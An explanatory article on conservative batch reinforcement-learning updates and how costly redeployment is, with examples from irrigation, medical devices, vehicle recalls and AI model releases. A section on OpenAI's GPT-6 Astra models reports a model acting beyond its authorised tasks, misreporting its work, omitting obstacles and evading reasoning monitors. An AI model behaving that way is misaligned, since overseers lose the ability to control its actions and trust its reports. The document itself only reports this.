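# Conservative batch policy updates when redeployment is rare or costly

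## Batch policy updates and what makes one a commitment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses a numerical reward to improve its decisions. In the standard form, the program repeatedly acts, receives a reward, and adjusts. In batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, engineers train a new decision rule on a fixed set of recorded experience and try nothing in the real environment until training is over. Someone then has to decide whether to replace the old rule with the new one. This decision is hard when the old rule works tolerably and the new one, once installed, will run for months or years, and researchers disagree about how to make it. Many want strong evidence that the new rule is no worse than the old one, and accept that a system held to this standard may never change.

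### The terms, applied to an irrigation controller

A hypothetical manufacturer makes controllers for the sprinkler valves in 2,000 almond orchards and ships new software once a year, before the growing season. Its controllers follow a real design. *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (Ding and Du, 2023) describes a system that sets how long each sprinkler will run, at 11 o'clock every night. The state is the soil moisture at the trees, today's weather and tomorrow's forecast. The action is the amount of water for each valve. The reward comes a day later and is negative if the soil has become drier or wetter than almond trees can stand. Otherwise it is positive, and it is larger when the system used less water.

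A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. It can be a neural network, as in Ding and Du's system, or a simple formula. One widely used formula sets the amount of irrigation equal to the water that soil and leaves have lost to the air since the last irrigation.

The return is the total reward over one course of interaction, usually with later rewards discounted:

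G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

For an orchard the natural course is a season. The researchers behind *Mimir* (2026), a study of irrigation controllers built on language models, score a season by a cost,

C = w_W·W + w_S·S + w_R·R + w_L·L,

where W is the water applied, S the accumulated water stress of the crop, R the runoff and L the water that drains away below the roots, all under one fixed set of weights. Reverse the sign and C is a return. They also report water use separately, but interpret it only together with the full cost, since a controller can always save water by letting the crop go thirsty. Comparisons between policies normally rest on the expected return, the average over all the ways a season might go.

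Suppose the manufacturer's controllers have so far run the weather-based replacement rule and logged every night. That rule is the behaviour policy, the one in use when the data was collected. The network that the engineers train from the logs is the candidate, and the policy it must match or beat is the baseline. The baseline and behaviour policy are usually the same rule, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) treats them as one. They differ if, say, the logs date from years when growers still set the valves by hand. Laroche, Trichelair and El Asri (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, allow for that case but note that it makes the baseline's performance harder to estimate. When the baseline produced the logs, an engineer can average the recorded returns. Otherwise the engineer has to reweight the records by how likely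 the baseline would have been to take the same actions, and such estimates vary widely.

If no candidate passes whatever test the manufacturer applies, the old rule stays in service for another year. We call this keeping the baseline.

### Online and batch learning

An online learner that waters too little on Monday can water more on Tuesday. Laroche and colleagues start from the observation that a good online trial improves the policy, while a bad one does modest harm and the program learns not to repeat it.

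Training an irrigation policy in an orchard takes too long, because a controller that makes one decision a night can try only 365 actions a year. Ding and Du estimate that it would take 384 years, so they trained their policy in a soil-water simulator, calibrated on two months of moisture readings from six trees and driven by ten years of weather records. This differs from training on the logs themselves, but either way the policy is finished before it reaches the field. In a 15-day trial on the same trees, it used up to 9.52% less water than the weather-based method, and they found no harm to the trees. The water savings are encouraging, but 15 days is too short to show any effect on yield. *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2022), a study of fertiliser and irrigation policies, describes a plan for field tests in which evaluation comes after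 the harvest, when the yield is known.

Suppose the manufacturer installs a candidate policy that waters too little on hot, windy nights. An online learner would underwater one orchard for one night, perhaps a few, before correcting the error. With batch updates, every orchard repeats the error on every such night until the next release. If the season has 20 such nights, that makes 40,000 wrong irrigations.

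The usual statement of the argument comes from Laroche and colleagues. In the January 2018 version of their paper, they observe that most real systems run on many separate devices and so cannot take new policies as often as online learning would require. When updates are rare, they write, "the commitment on the trial is too strong". They make much the same point in the 2019 version, which refers to devices that "cannot be patched quickly". Such a system still learns by trial and error, but each trial lasts until the next release, so a bad update may stay in force for a long time.

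*Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, by Laroche and Tachet des Combes, draws the same contrast between online learning, where bad policies "can be fixed promptly", and systems whose devices have too little bandwidth, memory and computing power for frequent policy changes. It adds that real systems seldom stop at one update. In crop management, dialogue systems and drug treatment, a fixed policy collects a batch of data, engineers may then replace the policy, and the process repeats. In this setting, called multi-batch or growing-batch, the policy in service this year determines what next year's data contain.

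Online and offline learning differ greatly in how many policies they use to collect data. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) separates the number of times a learner changes its data-collecting policy, I, from the number of observations it gathers under each one, B. The usual measure of efficiency is based only on the total number of observations, I × B. On standard simulated-robot tasks, Soft Actor-Critic, a well-known online algorithm, changes its policy after every observation, so it uses half a million to a million policies, while purely offline learning uses one. The paper's own method learned the tasks from scratch with 5 to 10 policies, each collecting 100,000 or 200,000 observations.

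That split suits the orchard manufacturer, who can collect another year of logs for almost nothing but must spend a good deal on another release. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from the same imbalance and shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, no fixed number of deployments is enough to reach a near-optimal policy in every problem, even with large batches of data between them. Updating rarely can therefore keep a system from reaching a near-optimal policy, even if no single update is harmful.

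### How large a commitment is

Three quantities define fairly precisely how much of a commitment a policy update is: how long the policy stays in force before anyone can replace it (the commitment period), how many people or devices it reaches at once, and how difficult or expensive it is to reverse, if it can be reversed at all.

If a bad candidate loses d per orchard per day against the baseline, N orchards running it for a commitment period of T days lose d × N × T in total. If the manufacturer notices the fault on day t and restores the old policy at a cost K, the total loss is d × N × t + K. Restoring the old policy reduces the total loss only if K is less than d × N × (T − t), the loss still to come.

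Suppose a bad candidate policy loses $3 a day at each of 2,000 orchards. Over a 200-day season, it costs $1.2 million. If the manufacturer notices after 30 days and can restore the old software over the air for $20,000, the total cost is $200,000. If a technician must instead drive to each orchard at $600 a trip, restoring the old software would cost $1.2 million and save only $1.02 million in further losses, so the manufacturer leaves in place a policy that everyone knows is worse.

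A policy can stay in place for a long time, or have wide reach, and still be a small commitment. Ding and Du's trial put only six trees at stake for 15 days. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe a code-completion service that handles over 400 million requests a day but gathers data and ships a new policy every hour and a half to two hours, so a bad policy affects many people very briefly. Advocates of caution worry about the case where all three quantities are large.

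K is also the quantity people are most likely to underestimate, because rolling back the software does not undo its effects. Almond trees in soil that gets too dry may discolour or die, and returning to last year's policy will not revive them. Laroche and Tachet des Combes expect a similar after-effect when the "devices" are people, because users leave after a bad experience, the next batch of data is then small, and the service may be slow to regain their trust.

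The same arithmetic applies to inaction. If the candidate would have been better by d, keeping the baseline for the season forgoes a gain of d × N × T. The baseline may also get worse during that time. Behdin and colleagues list reasons why a fixed policy gets worse after deployment: its own actions change the environment, outside conditions shift, the operator's goals change, and situations arise that training never covered. All of these could happen in an orchard. Salts could build up under one watering regime, valves could wear, the price of water could change, and a pest nobody had seen before could appear.

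### Two kinds of uncertainty

Before the season starts, the manufacturer does not know what return the candidate will earn, for two reasons. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, distinguishes them with two thought experiments. In the first, the same policy runs several times in a single, fully known environment. The returns differ because of weather and other chance events. This is called internal uncertainty. In the second, several environments are drawn from the range consistent with the data, and the policy runs many times in each. The average returns also differ between environments, because nobody knows which one is real. This is called parametric uncertainty.

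If M stands for the unknown environment, the standard decomposition of variance puts the two side by side:

Var(G) = E[Var(G | M)] + Var(E[G | M]).

The first term on the right comes from luck within an environment, and the second from ignorance about the environment. More logging can shrink the second term but not the first, because it doesn't make the weather less variable. In the bounds that Laroche and colleagues use, the possible error in an action's estimated effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times that action appears in the data for that state, so four times as many records halve it.

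The records also have to include the actions the candidate would take. The replacement rule always applies the same amount of water after the same weather. If the candidate proposes half that amount on hot nights, the logs contain no examples of it, and running the old rule for another ten years would add none. This problem recurs in nearly every later argument, because the policy that seems safest to keep may also be the one from which the manufacturer learns least about the alternatives.

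The two kinds of uncertainty also have different effects when a policy is deployed widely. Bad luck in one orchard tends to be offset by good luck in another, though less so in a drought, which hits the whole region at once. A mistaken belief about how fast the soil drains does not average out, because the same policy applies it in every orchard with that soil. Checking individual actions may not catch the mistake. Ding and Du's controller tests each proposed action against a soil model and substitutes the weather-based amount if the predicted moisture falls outside the permitted range. But the soil model comes from the simulator in which they trained the policy, so an error in it could affect both the policy and the check, and go undetected.

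The safety criteria in this literature concern parametric uncertainty. Their common form is safe policy improvement, which requires the new policy's expected return to be, with a chosen high probability, no more than a stated tolerance below the baseline's. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines the problem this way, and notes that the tolerance lets a policy qualify without improving on the baseline. Laroche and colleagues state that they target a given expected return for the trained policy and that guaranteeing a return on every run is a separate problem, so a policy could meet their criterion and still ruin one orchard in an unusually bad summer.

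### Four views on when to update

On one view, stated in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), an operator should adopt a new policy only if the data certify it against the baseline with high probability. Another view is that the operator should weigh the likely gains and losses over the whole commitment period and deploy whichever policy has the higher expected value. Laroche and Tachet des Combes represent a third position, that an operator who expects many rounds of updates should accept some risk in the early ones, because a rule that penalises exploration can keep the system from ever finding a much better policy. Others would rather shrink the commitment by making updates quicker and easier to undo. Behdin and colleagues go furthest in this direction, arguing that a deployed system which still receives a reliable reward signal should never stop learning, with fallback policies ready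 in case it misbehaves.

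## Deployments that fix a policy for months or years

The case for conservative updates depends on there being real systems that keep a policy fixed after deployment. Neither Laroche and colleagues nor Laroche and Tachet des Combes measure how long the systems they have in mind go between updates. In documented cases, the interval ranges from a few weeks to no update at all.

The cause of the delay between updates matters as much as its length. Sometimes the cause is physical, such as a slow radio link or a tree that bears fruit once a year. Sometimes a regulator has to approve the change. Quite often, the operator has chosen to update rarely and could update more often.

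### Slow links and small memories

Many growers connect soil sensors and valves through LoRaWAN, a long-range, low-power radio standard. At its slowest European settings, each message carries at most 51 bytes of data. The fair-use limits of The Things Network, a public LoRaWAN network, allow ten messages a day to each device. A new policy stored as a small neural network with 25,000 four-byte weights takes up 100,000 bytes, so sending it to one valve would take 1,961 messages, or just over 196 days.

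This is close to the worst case. A grower with a private network can send more messages and broadcast one file to every valve at once. Update time also depends heavily on the size of the policy. Adjusting the weather-based replacement rule might only require changing one multiplier, which fits in a single message. Replacing the formula with a neural network may therefore make every later correction slower.

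A device without enough memory for two versions of its software has to overwrite the old one to install the new one. If the transfer fails halfway, the device may be left with no working version.

Updating a pacemaker carries risk even when the new software is fine. In August 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced new firmware to close a security hole in 465,000 pacemakers made by Abbott. Each patient had to visit a clinic for the update, where the transfer took about three minutes. Based on earlier updates, the FDA estimated a 0.003% chance that a device would completely stop functioning and a 0.161% chance that an incomplete update would return it to its old firmware. At those rates, if every patient had accepted, about 14 pacemakers would have failed and about 750 updates would have been incomplete. The new firmware did not change the device's pacing, but a new pacing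 rule would have had to be installed the same way. For a device like this, a candidate policy that is only slightly better than the baseline may not be worth installing.

### Slow results

In farming and medicine, an operator can often change the policy quickly but won't know for a long time whether a change is needed. Laroche and colleagues give this delay as a separate reason for caution, since a treatment's outcome may take several years to appear.

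An almond orchard, for example, produces one crop a year, and its trees form much of the next year's blossom in late summer, so too little water after one harvest can reduce the next. A fair test of an irrigation policy therefore takes about two seasons, which allows about 12 consecutive tests in the roughly 25 years an orchard stays productive. Running different policies in different orchards in the same year gives more comparisons, but each one still takes about two seasons.

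Medical outcomes can take months to measure. The International Stroke Trial, which recruited 19,435 patients between 1991 and 1996, compared aspirin, heparin, both and neither, and counted deaths and disability six months after the stroke. A hospital that used this outcome to revise its treatment rule could only learn from patients who had their strokes at least six months earlier.

Postmenopausal hormone therapy shows how widely a policy can spread before its effects are well tested. *National Use of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy* (Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford, 2004) estimates that about 15 million American women a year were taking it around 1999. Many doctors believed it protected the heart. The Women's Health Initiative, a large trial, assigned 16,608 women to either a combination of oestrogen and progestin or a placebo, and stopped that comparison in July 2002 after an average of 5.2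 years. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, it found seven more coronary events, eight more strokes and eight more invasive breast cancers, but fewer hip fractures and bowel cancers.

Doctors changed course quickly. Hersh and colleagues found that prescriptions for the combination used in the trial fell by 66% between the first half of 2002 and the first half of 2003. The long commitment period therefore came from the years it took to get an answer, and had little to do with how hard it was to change a prescription. Stopping the drug did not help women who had already had a stroke. The reversal may have gone too far, because later analyses found a better balance of benefit and risk in women who start treatment near the menopause.

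### Permission to change: medical devices

In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before shipping a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even if the change is an improvement. For most moderate-risk devices, this is a premarket notification, or 510(k), which the FDA aims to decide on within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions. For a significant design change to a device in the highest risk class, the manufacturer files a supplement to the original approval, and the usual target is 180 days.

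A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer settle much of this in advance. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, cite the FDA's 2025 guidance on these plans as an example of a deployment process that the operator has to specify before it knows how future candidates will perform. The guidance asks for three things:

- a description of the planned modifications;
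- a protocol for developing, testing and installing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can ship changes that follow it without a new submission. The protocol includes acceptance criteria, and if a retrained version does not meet them, the current version stays in service.

The ordinary rule applies to any change outside the plan. For example, if the FDA has authorised a scan-reading program for adults only, a plan to retrain it on images from more hospitals would not let the manufacturer start selling it for children. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission. A manufacturer that withdraws or corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must report this to the FDA within ten working days.

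Of the practices here, this one is closest to a formal test against a baseline. Under the guidance, planned changes should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, although no single confidence level applies to every plan. Zhou and colleagues note that each version, once in service, becomes the benchmark for the next. If each update may fall short of the last by a small tolerance, ten updates could in principle all pass the test and together lose ten times that tolerance.

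### Permission to change: vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, governs software updates for vehicles in the European Union and elsewhere. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its update management system. Before each update, it must determine whether the new software affects anything the authorities checked when they approved the vehicle type. If it does, the manufacturer may need to extend that approval or get a new one before releasing the update.

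The regulation also requires that the vehicle be able to restore the previous version or go into a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops partway. This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle brake too late.

The United States does not apply this regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles and can ship software without prior approval, but they must recall it if it has a safety defect. In October 2020 Tesla gave some testers of its driver-assistance software a feature that let the car roll through certain all-way stop junctions at up to 5.6 miles an hour if it detected no other road users nearby. After meetings with the US road-safety regulator in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars. The next month it began switching the feature off by over-the-air update, so owners did not have to take their cars to a garage. The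 policy had been in force for about 15 months, and removing it took a few weeks.

In 2014 Toyota recalled 1.9 million Prius hybrids, some of them five years old, because their control software could overheat parts of the power electronics and, in the worst case, stop the car. Dealers had to install the correction. If each visit cost a hypothetical $100, the reversal cost K from the orchard example would be $190 million. In 2018 Toyota recalled 2.4 million hybrids, including cars from the earlier recall, because the first correction did not cover a further fault.

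Regulation can lengthen or shorten the time a policy stays deployed. An approval rule delays both good and bad updates, while a recall removes a policy that the manufacturer might otherwise have left in its vehicles.

### Models whose weights are public

A language model is also a policy, since it gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. How easily an AI laboratory can replace a model after release depends largely on who holds the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A laboratory that keeps the weights on its own servers can replace the model for everyone at once. If it publishes them, anyone can copy them, and the laboratory cannot recall the copies.

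OpenAI cited the inability to recall released weights as a reason for delaying its open-weight model in 2025. On July 11 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes one of OpenAI's tests. Researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks, as a malicious user might, and compared the result with other models. It did worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered through its own servers. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what was possible in biology. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to release the model. The comparison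 has a baseline, but it is unusual in taking as its candidate the worst policy the researchers could make from the model. They tested that policy because OpenAI would have no control over which version people ran after release.

The French company Mistral took a more gradual route with Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion weights. On October 6, 2026, it opened a preview that ran through its own interface and that it could still change or close. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead in open AI*, gave October 27 as the release date for the weights. Mistral published them on October 29, so the preview-only stage lasted 23 days.

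During those weeks Mistral collected feedback from developers and continued with reinforcement learning. It says the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work, rose from 28% for the preview to 41% for the final model, and refusals of harmful cyber requests rose from about 95% to 96.6%. These gains resemble a candidate passing a test against its baseline, but Mistral did not formally apply the batch criterion. The coding comparison also may not be like for like, because Mistral reported the preview's score itself and took the later one from an outside index.

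The preview is also weaker evidence than it seems, because developers who tried the model on October 6 used a version with three weeks less training than the one Mistral made irrevocable. What they learned about its faults applies to the final version only to the extent that the extra training did not change those faults.

At a refusal rate of 96.6%, the model still doesn't refuse about one harmful request in 30. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the company concedes the model could make real attacks easier and says it has adapted its safeguards. The same article notes that the licence allows further training, which can weaken the model's refusals. Fewer people can run the model than can download its weights, because it needs powerful hardware (all the examples in its documentation use eight graphics processors). This limits the release's reach but doesn't make it easier to reverse.

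### Phones and dated versions

A model on a phone falls between the two, because the company can replace it but each owner has to install the update. In October 2024 Apple began offering notification summaries written by a model on the phone. On December 13 the BBC complained that one of them had attributed a false story to it. Apple switched off summaries for news apps in iOS 18.3, which it released on January 27, 2025, 45 days after the complaint. The change only took effect on phones whose owners installed the update. If Apple had run the feature on its own servers, it could have turned it off for everyone the same day the BBC complained.

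AI companies sell access to dated versions of their models, which stay the same until a published retirement date. Business customers often want this because they have tested a product with one version and don't want its behaviour to change suddenly. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, announced its retirement in June 2025 and withdrew it on January 5, 2026, after 22 months. The company's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model.

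Here the customer chooses whether to keep the baseline, and can usually switch away from it by changing a line of code and repeating the tests. Once the baseline is retired, the customer has to accept some candidate, whether or not it has passed, and can't go back if it turns out worse. A strict rule of keeping the baseline until the data support a change can therefore be followed only while the baseline is available.

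### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but said on September 28 that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised tasks and on how it reported its work to users. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which Jain did not identify in the reported remarks.

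Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The models already in service remained in use. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only the week before.

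The baseline lasted only until November 17, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after the announcement. The launch had been planned for October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 extra days for an upgrade. The failed tests may not account for the whole delay, because OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off those systems' internet access.

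GPT-6.2 Astra was not better on every measure either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, in which the new model performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. The omissions are awkward because the way GPT-6.1 Astra reported its work was one of the reasons for holding it back. Perhaps the decline was smaller this time, or OpenAI thought stronger safeguards made up for it.

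Both decisions resemble the batch criterion in that OpenAI compared a candidate with the model in service and, in the first case, kept the old one. But OpenAI did not apply the criterion formally. Safe policy improvement compares only expected returns, whereas OpenAI had several measures that had moved in different directions and had to judge which mattered most. A rule that a candidate must be no worse on any measure would apparently have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra as well.

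The case also shows that caution can be justified even without a long commitment. OpenAI runs Astra on its own servers and could have withdrawn it, but a model that acts beyond its instructions can do damage within hours that withdrawing it would not repair.

OpenAI also largely decided how many people were exposed. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users in October, but released the everyday chat version of GPT-6.2 first to paying subscribers and business customers in November, with no release date for everyone else.

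### How the commitments compare

An operator can shorten some of these commitments by spending money, for instance on a faster radio link or on over-the-air updates in place of dealer visits, or by asking a regulator to approve a plan in advance. Spending cannot shorten others, such as the year between almond harvests. With open weights, the laboratory can choose whether to release them but cannot reverse the release afterwards.

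| Practice | What fixes the policy | How long | How many it reaches | What a reversal takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network sent to a valve over a slow public LoRaWAN link | Physics: 51 bytes a message, ten messages a day | About 196 days to send 100,000 bytes | 2,000 orchards in the hypothetical example | Another transfer of the same length, unless the device kept the old version |
| Abbott pacemaker firmware, 2017 | Physics and design: no installation at home | Until the patient visits a clinic | 465,000 devices | A clinic visit and a small risk of failure |
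| Almond irrigation | Physics: effects on this harvest and the next | About two seasons for a fair test | Every orchard on the policy | New settings, but damaged trees stay damaged |
| Hormone therapy before 2002 | Physics: illnesses take years to appear | 5.2 years on average in the trial that changed practice | About 15 million US women a year | A new prescription, but past illness remains |
| AI-enabled medical device, change outside its plan | Law: new FDA submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Review targets of 90 or 180 days, plus preparation | Depends on the device | Withdrawal or correction, with a report within ten working days if health is at risk |
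| Vehicle software under UN Regulation No. 156 | Law: approval if the update affects the approved type | Depends on the authority | All vehicles of the type | A further update, with approval where needed |
| Tesla's rolling stops | Choice, until the regulator intervened | About 15 months | 53,822 cars | An over-the-air update within weeks |
| Toyota Prius control software | Design: installation by a dealer | Up to five years | 1.9 million cars | A dealer visit for each car |
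| Apple's news summaries | Choice: the model runs on the phone | 45 days from the BBC's complaint to the update | Phones with the feature switched on | A system update by each owner |
| Claude 3 Opus | Choice: a dated version with a retirement date | 22 months | Customers who built on it | A switch to another version; no return after retirement |
| GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI shelved its successor | Choice: the candidate missed OpenAI's bar | 50 days until GPT-6.2 Astra | Astra's users | Replacement on OpenAI's servers |
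| Mistral Large 4 | Choice before release, physics afterwards | 23 days of revocable preview, then permanent | Anyone who downloads the weights and has the hardware | Impossible for copies already made |

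## The case for deploying only what the data certify as no worse

Advocates of a strict test before each update, including Laroche and colleagues, point out that a bad policy stays in force until the next release. But a long commitment period multiplies the gain from a good update by as much as the loss from a bad one, so it does not by itself favour the old policy. Advocates therefore also argue that losses will be larger than they appear because of lost trust, and more likely than they appear because of how engineers choose a candidate.

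Suppose a candidate has an even chance of gaining or losing $3 per orchard per day, and each grower pays the manufacturer $500 a year. The gains and losses in the orchards cancel on average. But if a bad season drives away one grower in ten, the manufacturer loses 200 customers and $100,000 a year for as long as they stay away. A good season probably won't attract as many new customers, because growers with healthy trees have little reason to notice that another company's controller would have done slightly better.

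The person who approves the update also has to trust it. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) observe that managers don't usually deploy an untested policy without some guarantee of how it will perform compared with the current one. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) think the lack of such guarantees is a major reason reinforcement learning isn't used where a bad policy could be costly or dangerous. If they are right, a strict test can lead to more updates, because a cautious manager would approve none without one.

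### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose the engineers train ten candidates, all exactly as good as the baseline. From the logs they estimate each candidate's gain with a standard error of $1 per orchard per day, which is roughly how far a typical estimate falls from the true gain. Each estimate is correct on average, but the engineers will want to ship the candidate with the highest estimate, and the highest of ten such estimates averages $1.54 above the true gain. Over a 200-day season at 2,000 orchards, the chosen candidate would appear to earn about $616,000 more than the baseline, although its true gain is zero.

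The average excess grows with the number of candidates, from 0.56 with two to 2.51 with a hundred. If the candidates differ, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet, provided that all the estimates are equally noisy and the engineers had no earlier reason to prefer one. But they should expect it to perform worse than its estimate.

Estimates are rarely equally noisy, though. If nine of the ten have a standard error of 0.5 and the tenth has a standard error of 3, the tenth will be the highest about 40% of the time, even though that candidate is no better than the others. Estimates are usually less precise for candidates that depart from the baseline in unusual ways, because fewer of the records are relevant to them. Choosing the highest estimate therefore favours the candidates the engineers know least about.

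The same thing happens during training. Many algorithms estimate the return to expect after taking each action in each state, called the action's value, and then prefer the action with the highest estimate. If one action appears only twice in the logs and both nights happened to go well, the algorithm will favour it. The estimated value of tonight's action also includes the estimated value of tomorrow's best action, so an overestimate for hot nights raises the estimates for every state that tends to lead to one. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes this problem for actions with little support in the data, whose values must be extrapolated, and the errors can spread through learning. If every nightly choice adds an overestimate of 0.01 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the long-run total is 0.01/(1 − 0.99), or 1.

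An engineer therefore can't assume the candidate's estimated return is accurate, even if every step of the calculation is correct. Most formal proposals for strict tests are ways to account for this.

### The percentile criterion

The most direct way to write down the strict requirement is the percentile criterion, which Laroche and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Delage and Mannor. Write ρ(π, M) for the expected return of policy π in environment M, and π_b for the baseline. After seeing the data, the operator considers some environments more probable than others, and chooses the policy that

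maximises E[ρ(π, M)]

subject to P(ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The average and the probability are both taken over the environments that the data do not rule out. The tolerance ζ is the largest shortfall the operator will accept, and δ is the maximum allowed probability of exceeding it.

Suppose 100 environments are equally probable given the data, with ζ = 0 and δ = 5%. A candidate then passes only if it does no worse than the baseline in at least 95 of them. Candidate A beats the baseline by 3 in 90 environments and falls short by 1 in the other 10, so it fails despite an average gain of 2.6. Candidate B beats the baseline by 0.5 in 96 environments and falls short by 5 in the other 4. It passes with an average gain of only 0.28.

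So the constraint limits how often an update may do harm, but not how much. A manufacturer that fears a disastrous season might reasonably prefer A, whose worst loss is a fifth of B's. The baseline always satisfies the constraint, since its shortfall against itself is zero in every environment.

Laroche and colleagues consider the average over environments impossible to measure and use the percentile criterion only as a starting point. The criteria below replace it with quantities an engineer can compute, or at least approximate, from logs.

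### A test on held-out data

Thomas and colleagues treat the training algorithm as something that may be wrong for any number of reasons and check its output on separate data. They call one recorded course of interaction a trajectory. In an orchard this would be one season of nightly records. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
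2. Use the training set to find a single candidate.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return.
4. Release the candidate if the bound reaches the required level. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The user chooses the required performance level and the permitted error rate δ. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set the level to an estimate of the existing policy's performance and δ to 5%. If the bound is valid, the procedure has at most a 5% chance of returning a policy that performs below the required level.

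Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the candidate's estimated gain over the required level averages 0.03 across the test trajectories, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a reasonably large test set, the 95% lower bound is approximately

mean − 1.645 × standard deviation/√n.

With 400 held-out trajectories, this gives 0.03 − 1.645 × 0.025, or about −0.011. A negative bound does not rule out that the candidate is slightly worse, so the baseline stays. With 1,600 trajectories and the same average, the bound is 0.03 − 1.645 × 0.0125, or about +0.009, so the candidate replaces the baseline. The decision changes only because there is more data, and the bound crosses zero at about 750 trajectories.

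In practice the average would also vary from one test set to another. If the true gain is 0.03, the candidate passes about one time in three with a test set of 400 trajectories and a little over three times in four with 1,600. Even with the larger set, the manufacturer would fairly often reject a real improvement of this size.

The trajectories come from the baseline, so the engineers reweight them to estimate what the candidate would have earned. For each night, they divide the candidate's probability of the recorded action by the baseline's, and they multiply these ratios over the season. Suppose the baseline halves the water on one hot night in ten, and the candidate would do so on five in ten. A hot night with half the water gets a ratio of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and a hot night with the full amount gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

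In a season with three hot nights, the weight is 125 if the baseline halved the water on all three, which happens in one season in a thousand. The weight is about 0.17 if the baseline halved it on none of them, which happens in 73% of seasons. One of the rare seasons therefore counts as much as 729 of the common ones, and a test set of 400 seasons may well contain no rare ones. With 20 hot nights, the weights vary far more. This variation is the main reason lower bounds for long trajectories tend to be very low.

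The manufacturer's actual baseline, the weather-based replacement rule, never halves the water. If the candidate always does so on hot nights, every season with a hot night gets a weight of zero, and the candidate's estimated return is zero. Thomas and colleagues note that the method underestimates a candidate's return when the candidate takes actions that the old policy never takes. This favors the baseline, but it also means that the candidate could never pass the test, however many of these logs were collected.

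The procedure picks one candidate before it uses the test set, because testing several could raise the chance of a mistake. If the engineers ran two candidates through the same test and released whichever passed, that chance could rise from δ to 2δ. With ten candidates that are only as good as the baseline, and independent estimates, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a single such candidate is chosen because it looked good by luck on the training data, its estimated gain on fresh trajectories still averages zero. A manufacturer that reuses the test set for its next release brings the problem back.

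Thomas and colleagues found that when the training set is small, the search tends to produce a policy that seems certain to pass but fails when they test it. To address this, they mix the new policy with the old one. In an equal mix, an action that the old policy takes with probability 0.4 must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. They choose the proportions by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the training set and checking on the rest.

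Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to compute the lower bound. The most cautious is a concentration inequality, which holds for any distribution of returns. Student's t-test assumes that the average is approximately normal. The bootstrap resamples the test data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies. They tested all three on simulated data with a long upper tail, which reweighted returns often have. A 95% bound is allowed to be too high in 5% of trials. In 100,000 trials, the concentration bound was never too high, and the bootstrap was too high in about 5%. The t-test's error rate started well below 5% and approached it as the sample grew.

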